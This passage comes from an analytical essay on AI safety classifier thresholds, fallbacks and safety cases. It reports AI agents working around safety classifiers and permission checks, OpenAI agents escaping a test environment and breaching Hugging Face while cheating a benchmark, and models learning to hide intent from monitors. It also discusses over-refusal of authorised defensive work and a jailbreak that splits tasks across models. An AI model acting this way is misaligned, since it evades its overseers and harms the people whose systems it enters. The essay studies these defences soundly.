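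Let *m*ᵢ be the harm if the main model handles case *i*, let *f*ᵢ be the harm if the fallback does, and let *s*ᵢ be the classifier's score. Total harm at threshold *t* is the sum of *m*ᵢ over the cases with *s*ᵢ below *t*, plus the sum of *f*ᵢ over the rest. A developer that records all three values for each case can estimate total harm at any threshold from one set of tests, provided attackers do not change their behaviour when the threshold changes. The developer also needs to include harmless requests in the tests, because false alarms go to the fallback too.

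The published results allow a rough estimate of how much a tighter threshold could matter. In the original coding test, Fable 5.1 answered only 369 requests itself. If these had gone to the fallback and it had failed at its average rate, there would have been about 36 more successful attacks, raising the overall success rate from 9.3% to 9.8%. For the stronger attacker, the same calculation gives about 2,500 more successful attacks and raises the rate from 57% to 89%. The assumed failure rate is probably too high, since requests that did not trigger the classifier may be weaker attacks.

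The effect of a flag can also differ between customers. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article about independent tests of Fable 5, Anthropic's Claude Code switched flagged tasks to Opus 4.8, while the programming interface refused them unless the tester had turned on a fallback. Tightening one threshold could therefore block more requests for some customers and send more to a weaker model for others. Some testers tried to measure Fable 5 alone, but only those who counted refusals and fallbacks as part of the product measured the layered system.

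### Harmless work that the classifiers stop

Comparing two versions of one model can also show how much false alarms reduce performance. paddo reports Anthropic's scores on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 tasks in fields such as computational biology, physics simulation and formal proof. Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks on which an earlier, less precise version of its cyber safeguards intervened. According to paddo, none of the tasks concerns cybersecurity.

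Each score has a standard error of about two points, so the 5.1-point gap could be partly due to chance. The result is still a useful example of a false alarm that is easy to miss, because the user gets an answer, though from a less capable model.

An agent may also try to finish its task after a safeguard stops it. While monitoring its own staff's use of a model, Anthropic found cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks. These and other kinds of incident together occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. Anthropic says the model was trying to complete the user's task and had no independent goal.

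A tighter threshold would block more harmless work and so give a model more occasions to work around the block. Anthropic's figures show that models sometimes do this, but not whether they do it more often as classifiers become stricter. A developer could test this by giving agents the same harmless tasks at several thresholds and counting the workarounds.

### Defences that let more through

Fallbacks are only one way that adding a safeguard can make a system worse. In *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 11 published defences on six open models. They gave each combination unsafe requests from the XSTest collection of test prompts and used another model to judge whether it refused. These requests are plain questions, so the results are weak evidence about skilled attackers.

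The following are the percentages of unsafe requests that each model accepted with no defence and with five of the eleven.

| Defence | DeepSeek | Gemma | Llama | Mistral | Phi | Qwen |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 18.1 | 11.1 | 7.5 | 28.0 | 31.5 | 15.0 |
| Self-Defend | 8.5 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| PriorityGoal | 7.5 | 11.5 | 25.6 | 10.6 | 7.5 | 18.6 |
| PPL | 18.0 | 11.0 | 7.0 | 27.5 | 28.0 | 14.0 |
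| Retokenization | 33.2 | 13.5 | 16.5 | 25.5 | 18.6 | 18.5 |
| Self-Paraphrase | 24.1 | 21.0 | 31.5 | 31.2 | 30.2 | 19.1 |

Self-Defend, which makes the model examine a request before answering, worked on every model. PriorityGoal, which adds instructions about safety, cut the acceptance rate on Phi by three quarters but more than tripled it on Llama. Self-Paraphrase, which has the model reword the request first, made five of the six models less safe.

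In 22 of the study's 65 combinations of model and defence, the model accepted more unsafe requests than it did with no defence. Many of these differences are too small to mean much. Zhang and colleagues report using 250 unsafe requests, but their percentages move in steps of about half a point, which fits 200, so a difference of one point would be only two requests. The increase on Llama with Self-Paraphrase, from about 15 accepted requests to 63, is much too large to be chance.

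Zhang and colleagues suggest that rewording often preserves the harmful intent. That would explain why Self-Paraphrase fails to help, but not why it makes the system less safe. It probably does so because the model's refusal training works less well on the new wording. If so, Self-Paraphrase breaks the proof's assumption that the other safeguards behave as before.

Defences that refused more prompts were not reliably safer. Self-Defend was the strongest defence against unsafe requests, but with it Gemma fully refused more than half of a set of harmless prompts that contained sensitive words. PPL, a filter that flags text to which a language model assigns low probability, rejected many ordinary harmless questions. It barely changed how often unsafe requests were accepted, partly because they were in normal English, which such a filter is not designed to catch. Self-Paraphrase rarely refused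 harmless prompts but was the least effective defence.

These experiments add whole defences to a model instead of tightening a threshold. They show that two safeguards can interfere with each other and that the interference depends on the model. A developer that replaces the main model should therefore repeat its tests even if it leaves every threshold unchanged.

### Constitutional classifiers

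Two generations of Anthropic's constitutional classifiers show that better detectors can ease the trade-off between missing harmful content and refusing harmless requests. Anthropic trains the classifiers on examples that a language model generates from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version. An early prototype withstood more than 3,000 estimated hours of attempts to find a method that would work on most forbidden questions, but it refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

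An improved version cut the success rate of automatically generated attacks from 86% to 4.4%. It raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and compute use by 23.7%. The 2026 successor by Cunningham and colleagues refused 0.05% of real traffic. It also held up well against more than 1,700 hours of attacks, though the two red-teaming efforts are not directly comparable.

Anthropic also changed the detectors, so the lower refusal rate does not show that a looser threshold is safe. The newer classifiers evaluate an answer with the conversation that led to it, and they also use the main model's internal activations as evidence. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that training the main model against a monitor can teach it to hide what the monitor is meant to detect, which makes this approach riskier than improving the detector.

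In a two-stage design like the newer one, the effect of tightening a threshold also depends on which stage it belongs to. Anthropic uses a similar design for Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards. A probe that reads the model's activations screens all traffic, and a separate language model examines whatever the probe flags. The system uses both results to determine whether to block the conversation.

A stricter probe mostly sends more requests to a second check, and if that check is accurate, few of them are then blocked or passed to a fallback model. Tightening the final decision directly increases the number of requests that are blocked or passed on. A developer that wants to catch more attacks therefore has reason to try tightening the probe first. It would still have to test the complete system, because the probe's result also counts towards the final decision.

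## What deployed AI safeguards have shown

Tests like Anthropic's count successful attacks, but they can't measure what happens to people whose legitimate work a safeguard interrupts. In July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, publicly described such an interruption. The commercial AI models it turned to while investigating a break-in had refused to help.

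### The Hugging Face refusals

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how an AI agent used a malicious dataset to run code on one of the company's machines. The agent then collected login credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that the attackers were OpenAI models that had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a benchmark.

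Hugging Face had noticed the intrusion with the help of its own AI system for sorting security alerts. To work out what the agent had done, the company's staff first sent a log of more than 17,000 events to leading language models hosted by other companies. The log was full of real attack commands and exploit code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The staff then ran the analysis on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run on their own machines. Hugging Face says the AI analysis took hours, while such work usually takes days.

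The documented harm from the refusals is small. The disclosure does not give the number of blocked requests or the staff time lost. It credits the AI analysis with reconstructing the timeline, listing the credentials the agent had touched and separating real damage from decoys. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety* claims that GLM-5.2 also helped contain the intrusion. But Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes a later technical account in which Hugging Face says it recovered some of the agent's logs while already stopping the attack. The refusals therefore probably delayed the company's understanding of the attack more than they delayed the agent's removal.

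A slow analysis could still have left stolen credentials usable for longer, though there is no sign that it did. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked Hugging Face on 20 July to revoke the credentials it had found, and Hugging Face replied that it had already done so. An organisation without the hardware or staff to run a large model might have fared worse.

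Hugging Face advised other defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an incident. It also wrote that its experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". That seems right, because an attacker could submit the same commands to get help improving them. A slightly looser threshold would probably still have blocked the log, since working exploit code should score above almost any threshold. The case shows that a false alarm can hinder a defender during an attack, but it doesn't show that any provider had set its threshold too tight.

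### Refusals in a defence competition

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed a larger sample of 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which teams of American students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request served an authorised defensive purpose, so every refusal was a false alarm.

The three models refused 12.2% of the requests overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o refused 10.2% and Llama 3.3 refused 6.6%. The researchers' text-matching rules also counted vague answers as refusals. All three models date from 2024, so the rates are a poor guide to current products.

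Requests containing words such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell" had a refusal rate of 30.5%, against 11.2% for the rest. The words may not be the whole cause of this difference, because people use them more in some tasks than in others, and refusal rates varied widely by task. They also explain only a small share of refusals. The published percentages imply that about 120 of the 2,390 requests contained such words, and that these requests account for fewer than 40 of the 291 refusals. Campbell and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, having found that they could predict refusals fairly well from a numerical representation of a request's overall meaning, but hardly better than chance from its security vocabulary and claims of authorisation.

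Stating that the work was authorised made refusal more likely. The models refused 21.8% of requests that included a phrase such as "I'm on the blue team" (the defending side), against 11.6% of those without one. When the researchers reworded the first group of requests to leave out the claim, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. This is better evidence of cause than the first comparison, because the tasks stayed the same. The paper also reports a 50% refusal rate for requests with both a security term and a claim of authorisation, but that figure seems to rest on only about ten requests.

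The models refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (closing off ways into a system) and 34.3% of those about malware, but none about log analysis. Yet the hosted models refused to analyze logs for Hugging Face. The students' log questions used little of the language of attacks, while Hugging Face submitted large amounts of material from the attack itself. A developer that tested its safeguards only on questions like the students' would have missed the problem.

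Campbell and colleagues argue that refusals hinder defenders more than attackers, who can use models without safeguards. Refusal rates alone don't establish this, because the harm depends on how long it takes, for example, a student who gets a refusal to rephrase the question or do the work by hand. The researchers expect refusals to hinder autonomous defensive agents more because these agents cannot rephrase. That may be too pessimistic, since Anthropic has caught its own agents working around classifiers, but relying on agents to bypass safeguards is not a safe alternative to giving them permission.

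### Different thresholds for verified users

A typed claim of authorisation is weak evidence, because an attacker can type it too. Anthropic lists accepting such claims more readily as one of the ways Mythos 5.1 behaves worse than Opus 5. In verified-access programmes, the developer checks outside the conversation who the user is and what work they do, then gives that account looser safeguards.

Loosening a safeguard's threshold for vetted users can reduce expected harm. Under the formula for the best threshold, tightening needs a higher likelihood ratio to be worthwhile when harmful requests are rarer or false alarms do more damage. Vetting should make harmful requests rarer, and a false alarm may do more damage when the user is defending a hospital's network than when the user is curious.

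In the invented stack, 1 request in 10,000 is harmful. Suppose a false alarm does 1/10,000 as much harm as a miss. Suppose also that 1 request in 100,000 from vetted defenders is harmful, and that for this group a false alarm does 1/1,000 as much harm as a miss.

| | General public | Vetted defenders |
|---|---:|---:|
| Likelihood ratio needed to justify tightening | 1 | 100 |
| Ratio for the step from loose to tight | 3.75 | 3.75 |
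| Worth tightening? | Yes | No |

For the vetted group, even the loose threshold does slightly more harm than good, because its ratio compared with no classifier is 80. The same classifier can therefore be too loose for one group and too strict for another, so any single threshold will be wrong for at least one of them.

Anthropic's programmes follow this logic, although they mostly change which subjects a classifier covers, not its numerical threshold. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* reports that before Fable 5 appeared, about 200 organisations had access to Claude Mythos through Project Glasswing, a programme for cyber defenders. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes two more programmes. The Cyber Verification Program offers certain less capable Claude models with reduced cyber safeguards, and Anthropic plans to add Mythos models. The Life Sciences Verification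 Program gives professionals Mythos 5.1 with safeguards suited to biological research but keeps its other safeguards in place.

Anthropic also offers a narrower alternative, Claude Security, which scans a customer's code for vulnerabilities and suggests repairs. It runs on Mythos 5.1 and is open to all customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan, who can use the stronger model for this one defensive task without direct access to it.

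OpenAI applies a stricter refusal boundary to accounts it considers higher risk. It needs evidence of danger to do this, and evidence of legitimacy to relax safeguards for verified users. A new attacker has given the developer neither, so the ordinary safeguards apply.

Verification has weaknesses. It takes time, so a defender has to enrol before an attack. It also leaves people out, as when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 and only a set of American organisations could use it. A verified account is also worth stealing, because whoever controls it gets the looser safeguards. The agent that broke into Hugging Face collected credentials as it went. A developer that estimates the share of harmful requests by considering only honest customers will therefore set the threshold for verified accounts too loosely.

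A developer that cannot tell which users a restriction covers may apply it to everyone. On 12 June 2026, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic suspended both models for all users because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to its post *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

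### Claude Fable 5 from June to September

The suspension came three days after Fable 5's launch. By September, Anthropic had changed the safeguards several times, in both directions.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Published about false alarms | Published about misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Launch with cautious settings | Fallbacks in under 5% of sessions | No universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of a bug bounty |
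| 1 July | Stricter, retrained cyber classifier | More benign coding flagged, no figure | One reported bypass blocked in over 99% of cases |
| 7 August | Narrower, retrained biology classifier | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks | No miss rate |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1, with a narrower cyber category | About 60% fewer cyber interventions per Claude Code session | Top score on a test of harmful requests, no critical jailbreak found |

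A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works on a wide range of harmful tasks. In a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders to find flaws.

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said it had tuned the safeguards cautiously so that it could release the model both safely and quickly, and that they were stricter than ideal. The evidence on harmful requests they missed came from people trying to break them. One outside tester found that Fable 5 complied with none of its harmful single-message cyber requests, even when the tester added any of 30 public jailbreak techniques. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief test. These tests show a good deal about how hard the safeguards were to beat, but they don't measure how many harmful requests got past them in ordinary use.

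*Redeploying Fable 5* gives a further reason for caution, which is that many jailbreaks get a user only slightly past the point where a classifier would normally act. If the classifier already blocks a band of probably harmless requests, such a jailbreak yields something harmless. This is the closest an AI developer has come to reactor engineers' argument for a safety margin. A wide margin causes many false alarms, and Anthropic made Fable 5's cyber margin wider than in any earlier launch.

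Researchers at Amazon then found a bypass, and their report led to the export controls. Their technique got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, but conceded that the classifier would flag harmless coding and debugging more often.

The July change clearly reduced the classifier's misses, but it is much less clear that it prevented any harm. Anthropic found in tests that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the same demonstration. One of those models was Opus 4.8, which received the requests the classifier blocked. Opus 4.8 could therefore do what the classifier had stopped Fable 5 from doing, if its own safeguards allowed it. According to Anthropic, the cases the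 classifier newly caught were low-risk whichever model handled them, while the new false alarms affected ordinary programmers.

The change could prevent a worse breach by blocking early a technique that reaches the margin today but might reach further with some work. Anthropic also built the classifier while the export controls were in force, in close contact with the government, and the practical alternative may have been no Fable 5 at all. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reports that more than 40 security experts had already signed a letter objecting to the suspension. They said the government had "taken the best models away from defenders" and argued that the risk did not justify the suspension. The letter gives their expert judgement but does not measure harm.

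The August change loosened the biology safeguards. Anthropic said launching with a very broad classifier had let it release the model weeks or months sooner, while research on a more precise one continued. After the update, Fable 5 could answer more questions about symptoms and laboratory results, but still passed questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5.

Anthropic has described the 85% reduction in two ways. In August it referred to all biology-related fallbacks, and in September to benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. Only the September figure is a false-alarm rate, because the August figure would also include any harmful requests that the new classifier no longer caught. The difference is probably small, since almost all of these requests are harmless. Neither figure measures how many harmful requests the classifier misses.

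The September figure is similarly ambiguous, because some of the 60% reduction comes from permitting what was previously forbidden rather than from a better detector. Fable 5.1 is now allowed to search source code for vulnerabilities, which Fable 5's safeguards deliberately blocked. Anthropic still blocks searches of compiled programs because it reasons that the people doing them are more often attackers, while people who have the source code are more often defenders. This may well be a sensible place to draw the line.

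Anthropic published more about misses in September than in August. Fable 5.1's classifiers got a perfect score on a test of known harmful requests, and the system was about as hard for an automated attacker to break as Fable 5. But a perfect score has limited value for judging a threshold, because if the old and new settings both catch every example, the test cannot show which one misses more of the difficult cases outside it.

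OpenAI has likewise warned that extra checks on GPT-6 Astra, which it released that month, may slow, pause or stop defensive work. The effect on defenders could differ between the two companies. When Anthropic passes a request to a weaker model, the defender may still get a usable answer, as Hugging Face did from GLM-5.2. A pause or stop gives the defender no answer, but it is obvious, so the defender can look for another tool. OpenAI's warning includes no estimate of how often the checks would disrupt defensive work or how much damage that would do.

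### What block counts leave out

Developers can count every block because the system records each one, but a miss usually leaves no record. If the developer of the invented stack moved from the tight threshold back to the loose one, they would easily see flags drop by about 40,000 a day. The 15 additional harmful requests that the classifier missed would look like ordinary traffic unless somebody investigated them or a victim came forward.

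A block also doesn't show that the safeguard prevented harm. The model might have refused anyway, the user might have lacked the skill to use the answer, or they might have found it elsewhere. A developer can hardly let suspected attackers proceed to see what would have happened without the block. Developers also can't see most of the harm from false alarms. Anthropic's records would show that a session fell back to Opus 4.8, but not that a repair took a day longer as a result.

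Some interventions may not be visible to the user. Fable 5 launched with hidden restrictions on requests about developing advanced language models. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic soon decided to make them visible and apologised for "the wrong tradeoff". Customers who don't know that a safeguard has acted cannot report a false alarm, so a count of complaints would have underestimated how often these restrictions were applied by mistake.

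Stored conversations help developers find attacks that their safeguards missed. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it began keeping all traffic to its most capable models for 30 days, partly to detect new jailbreaks and attacks spread over many requests. An investigator who learns of a new technique can search past conversations for it. In September the company relaxed this rule for business customers who had objected to it. Anthropic is building a system that stores the data on infrastructure the customer controls, and until that is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.1 with no retention. For those customers, Anthropic gave up much of its ability to find missed attacks afterwards, in the same release that narrowed what its cyber classifier blocks.

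The changes to Fable 5 between June and September cannot show whether any one of them made the system safer. The model, the categories and the classifiers changed together, there was no comparison group, and serious misuse is too rare to show up in so short a time.

### Where refused users go

Displacement is especially hard to observe because people who leave no longer appear in the developer's records. Hugging Face's switch to GLM-5.2 is a well-documented example. The providers could no longer see the company's work, but the work was legitimate and the switch did no apparent harm. The switch also had the advantage of keeping the attack data, including the credentials in it, on the company's own machines.

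Some ordinary customers may also be considering a move. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes customers' requests among AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of its interventions. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) gives no numbers and does not say which models they would use instead. A routing company also benefits when customers spread their work among several developers.

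Neither example involves an attacker. When Hugging Face published its disclosure, it did not know whether the intruder had used a jailbroken commercial model or an unrestricted open one. Either would have been consistent with the idea that safeguards hamper defenders while attackers go elsewhere. The intruder turned out to be OpenAI's own models under test, so the incident is not evidence that a refusal pushed an attacker to a less protected system. It is plausible that attackers switch systems, but the claim is based on other models being available, not on any count of people who switched.

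An attacker may be able to keep using a safeguarded model for part of a task and get the rest from another model. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired to test Fable 5.1, spent about 74 hours trying to reproduce attacks on publicly known vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic, the testers never obtained a working attack from Fable 5.1 alone. Fable 5.1 blocked requests that stated the goal openly, but in ten sessions the testers split the task into requests that looked defensive or educational. In four of those sessions, they reached a working attack by adding a weaker second model, which supplied the critical steps.

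Anthropic's policy allows each of these smaller requests, so a classifier strict enough to catch them would also block a great deal of normal programming. Anthropic expects that less capable models could have done as well without help, in which case Fable 5.1 contributed little. If that's wrong, the remedy is probably to look for patterns across conversations, though this would not reveal what the attacker asked the other model.

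### Whether open models help defenders more

Displacement does more damage if the models people move to are capable and have no safeguards, so the dispute over open-weight models matters when setting thresholds. Cybersecurity Dive reports that 76 companies published a letter supporting open-weight models in July 2026, and that 37 companies launched the Open Secure AI Alliance the following Monday. The letter, as published by Microsoft (2026), argues that open models "broaden defensive capability" because many teams can use them to find and fix vulnerabilities. It also warns that a few closed models are single points of failure.

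The Alliance's founding statement uses the Hugging Face incident as its example. In it, NVIDIA argues that defenders need models they can inspect, adapt and run themselves, because otherwise they are limited in how they can respond when speed matters most. The incident supports part of this argument, since Hugging Face did need a model that no outside provider could block. It doesn't show that open models help defenders more than attackers, because no attacker in the incident used one.

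Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejected the letter's general claim. In a reply published by Anthropic, he wrote that broad access was at least as likely to help attackers more than defenders. His main example is biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while a defense would take years even in the best case. He wanted developers to test for such risks before releasing a model, and said Anthropic was not seeking a ban on open models. The Stack's *Anthropic insists it's not pushing open weight AI ban, but* reports that Anthropic stayed out of the Alliance because of his concern about abuse.

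Axios notes that Amodei has also argued that a developer cannot revoke or update an open model once people have downloaded it. Nvidia responds, correctly, that misuse is not unique to open systems and that developers must manage it everywhere, but this does not address Amodei's point. Anthropic could replace its cyber classifier within weeks of Amazon's report, whereas the developer of an open model can publish a safer version but can't make anyone use it.

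Both sides have commercial reasons for their positions. Nvidia sells the chips that people need to run open models, and Anthropic competes with those models. Amodei acknowledged that a ban would protect American companies like his from competition, but said this "has never been my goal" (Axios, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, 2026).

Their strongest examples also come from different fields, so both could be right. Defenders can sometimes fix a software flaw the day they find it, so giving everyone better tools for finding flaws may favour defence, at least where people install patches promptly. Nobody can update a population's immunity that quickly, so a developer would have reason to accept more misses in cybersecurity than in biology. Anthropic's changes have roughly followed this pattern. By September, Fable 5.1 could look for software vulnerabilities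 but still could not answer virology requests.

A tight threshold on a closed model also prevents less harm when an open model is nearly as capable, because blocked attackers lose little by switching. False alarms do less damage too, provided that the blocked defenders can run the open model. The threshold therefore has the most effect on both attackers and defenders when the closed model is far ahead. To judge that effect, a developer needs to know how well the available alternatives perform at both attack and defence. GLM-5.2 was good enough to analyse the attack on Hugging Face, but that doesn't show it could have carried one out.

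## Safety cases for a change of threshold

A developer that wants to tighten a threshold can write down why it expects the whole system to become safer, so that others can look for mistakes before the change takes effect. Engineers in rail, aviation and nuclear power call this kind of document a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is "acceptably safe to deploy in a given context".

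### How a safety case is built

A safety case consists of a claim, such as "fewer than 1% of harmful requests get a harmful answer", evidence, such as test results, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. Authors usually split a large claim into smaller ones. Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues recommend taking each hazard in turn, stating what dealing with it adequately would mean, and identifying the evidence that this has been achieved. They warn that both the evidence and the argument will usually be imperfect.

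Many authors draw the argument as a diagram, most often in Goal Structuring Notation. According to *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025), all such notations build on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's account of inductive argument from the 1950s. The evidence in an inductive argument makes the conclusion likely but does not prove it, so a good case also records doubts. If a developer supports a claim about its classifier with 2,000 test attacks, all in English, it should note that limit and either test other languages or explain why it accepts the gap.

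### Where AI safety cases stand

The UK AI Security Institute published templates for AI safety cases in 2024, according to Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Cases*. That November, Bloomfield and Rushby, two specialists in critical systems, presented a critique at the institute's conference on AI safety frameworks. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024), they argue that safety is a property of a whole system in its environment, and that AI companies examine too little of either. They attribute all modern aircraft failures to engineers setting the wrong safety requirements, and none to errors in verifying that software met its requirements. A developer could make the same mistake by verifying that its classifier catches 95% of attacks without asking what happens to the requests it stops.

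Their longer report, *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, recommends relying as little as possible on AI components and surrounding them with simpler guards that engineers can fully understand. It also notes that complex systems often fail through unexpected interactions between parts that all work as specified. Its examples include Three Mile Island and Fukushima.

OpenAI began to adopt safety cases after its models broke into Hugging Face. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes that developers be required to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning (training by reward) run on a frontier model. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because new capabilities make AI harder to analyse than aircraft or reactors. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a detailed account in Chinese,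 describes two useful rules. Someone from another team must write a dissent looking for flaws in the case, and the training team must answer it. Any senior reviewer can then veto the run.

These guidelines cover training, not deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out, so they do not apply to a classifier in a public product. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi praises them but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI.

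By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the company's new processes and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use or from internal use to customers. Outside assessors also began to examine OpenAI's models and safeguards. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, one of them, Apollo Research, is testing four claims, including that training did not reward models for subverting their developers and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt to do so. Apollo will also publish the questions it could not assess. thezvi notes that the assessors have less access than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

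In December, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed requiring companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to exceed an agreed limit on capability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes the requirement as triggered by a more capable model, so a developer that changed a safeguard's threshold but kept the same model would not have to show anything new.

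### How reactor operators review a change

A safety case describes a system at particular settings. If the case relies on evidence of how well reviewers did at the old threshold, that evidence may no longer support it once a tighter classifier sends them more flags. A new protection can also bring new hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of engineers who add a fire suppression system to an aircraft's electronics bay and must then consider what happens if that system fails.

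American reactor operators follow a rule that decides which changes need the regulator's approval. It is section 50.59 of the federal regulations on energy, eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*. An operator must get a licence amendment if a change alters the technical specifications in its licence or meets any of eight criteria. In summary, these ask whether the change would:

- more than minimally increase the frequency of a known accident or the likelihood of a known equipment malfunction;
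- more than minimally increase the consequences of either;
- make possible a new type of accident, or a malfunction with a new result;
- exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material;
- depart from the method of analysis on which the plant's safety case relies.

A change that meets even one criterion needs NRC review. The operator cannot avoid review by arguing that the change makes ten accidents less likely and only one more likely. But the rule determines who has to approve a change, not whether the change is safe, and the NRC may well approve one that meets several criteria. An operator that concludes it needs no amendment must still explain why in writing and keep the record.

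The rule also applies to changes that look cautious. If a licence sets a maximum for a trip setpoint, an operator might be able to choose a lower setpoint without altering the licence, but it would still have to ask whether more frequent trips made some accident more likely. An AI developer following a similar rule would have to review a tighter classifier if flagged requests went to a fallback model, since the fallback might answer a request that the main model would have refused.

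Before 1999, the test under the rule was whether a change involved an "unreviewed safety question". The NRC (1999) considered replacing that phrase with criteria that allowed minimal increases in risk, so it needed to define "minimal". The staff proposed that an increase in the consequences of an accident would be minimal if it was at most 10% of the gap between the calculated value and the regulatory guideline. If a calculated radiation dose were 15 units and the guideline 25, an increase of 1 unit would count as minimal. An advisory committee told the NRC that the 10% figure lacked sufficient justification.

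Small changes can also add up. Under the current rule, each change is compared with a safety analysis that already includes the previous ones. Ten changes that each use 10% of the remaining gap would together use 65% of the original gap. A developer that tightened a threshold in ten small steps could have the same problem, so it should also compare each new setting with the original.

PolicyRisk's *NRC Issues New Risk-Informed Change Guide* reports that these criteria may not suit a plant whose licence relies heavily on a probabilistic risk assessment. Such an assessment adds up risks, while the criteria consider them separately. A case for a new threshold needs both the total, which shows whether the change is worthwhile, and the separate criteria, which can reveal a danger that the total left out.

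### When good results lower confidence

Adding favourable evidence to a safety case does not always make it stronger. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, study an idealised case for a software protection system. The claim is that the system fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 occasions when it has to act. The argument has two parts:

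- **Testing:** engineers run the system on many simulated demands, and an oracle, which distinguishes correct outputs from wrong ones, finds no failures.
- **Verification:** engineers establish that the software matches its specification.

The oracle may accept wrong outputs, and the specification may describe the wrong behaviour. These errors are likely to occur together, because one misunderstanding can cause both.

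Littlewood and Wright define confidence as the probability that an expert assigns to a claim, and doubt as the probability that the claim is false. In one fairly plausible example, successful verification reduces doubt to a third of what testing alone left. But they find that successful verification can also increase doubt.

In this example with invented figures, an expert imagines 1,000 systems that have passed testing and divides them according to how likely the expert thinks each possibility is.

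| Possibility | After testing | After verification too |
|---|---:|---:|
| Specification right, software perfect | 300 | 300 |
| Specification right, software flawed but good enough | 595 | 0 |
| Specification right, software not good enough | 5 | 0 |
| Specification wrong, software good enough | 80 | 80 |
| Specification wrong, software not good enough | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 1,000 | 400 |
| Share not good enough | 2.5% | 5% |

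1. If the specification is right, only perfect software passes verification here. This removes the 5 unacceptable systems, but also 595 acceptable ones.
2. If the specification is wrong, Littlewood and Wright make the conservative assumption that any software passes. All 100 of these systems remain.
3. Passing is therefore more likely if the specification is wrong, so the expert's probability that it is wrong rises from 10% to 25%.
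4. Software with a wrong specification is more often unacceptable, partly because a faulty oracle may have hidden its failures during testing.
5. The expert's doubt about the original claim doubles, from 2.5% to 5%.

The result depends on what the expert believed beforehand. If 800 of the 1,000 systems had been perfect and only 95 flawed but good enough, doubt would have fallen to 2.2%. Littlewood and Wright take no position on whether real experts have beliefs that produce the paradox.

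Something similar could happen when a classifier gets a perfect score on a test of harmful requests. A perfect score is more likely if the test is too easy or its examples leaked into the training data. A developer that already suspected either problem should suspect it more after seeing the score, and might also put less trust in the classifier's results on other tests that used similar examples.

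In Littlewood and Wright's model, verification changes the expert's confidence in the software but not the software's safety. Changing a threshold can change both, in opposite directions. Suppose a developer tries 3,000 attacks against its stack at the loose threshold and none succeeds. It can be 95% confident that the success rate for attacks like these is below about 0.1%. If it then tightens the threshold and tries only 100 attacks, again without a success, it can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3%. The stack may have become safer, but the developer has less evidence that the rate is below 1%. The remedy is to run more tests at the tighter threshold rather than restore the old one.

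A developer can also have a strong safety case for a system after a change that did harm. Suppose the change raises the success rate from 0.1% to 0.5%, and the developer measures the new rate with a test large enough to make it very confident that the rate is below 1%. The case for the system would be strong even though the success rate had risen. A case for a change must therefore include the claim that expected harm is lower at the new threshold than at the old one.

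### Five claims to test

The proof that tightening cannot do harm relied on five assumptions. Each can become a claim that supports the comparative one.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
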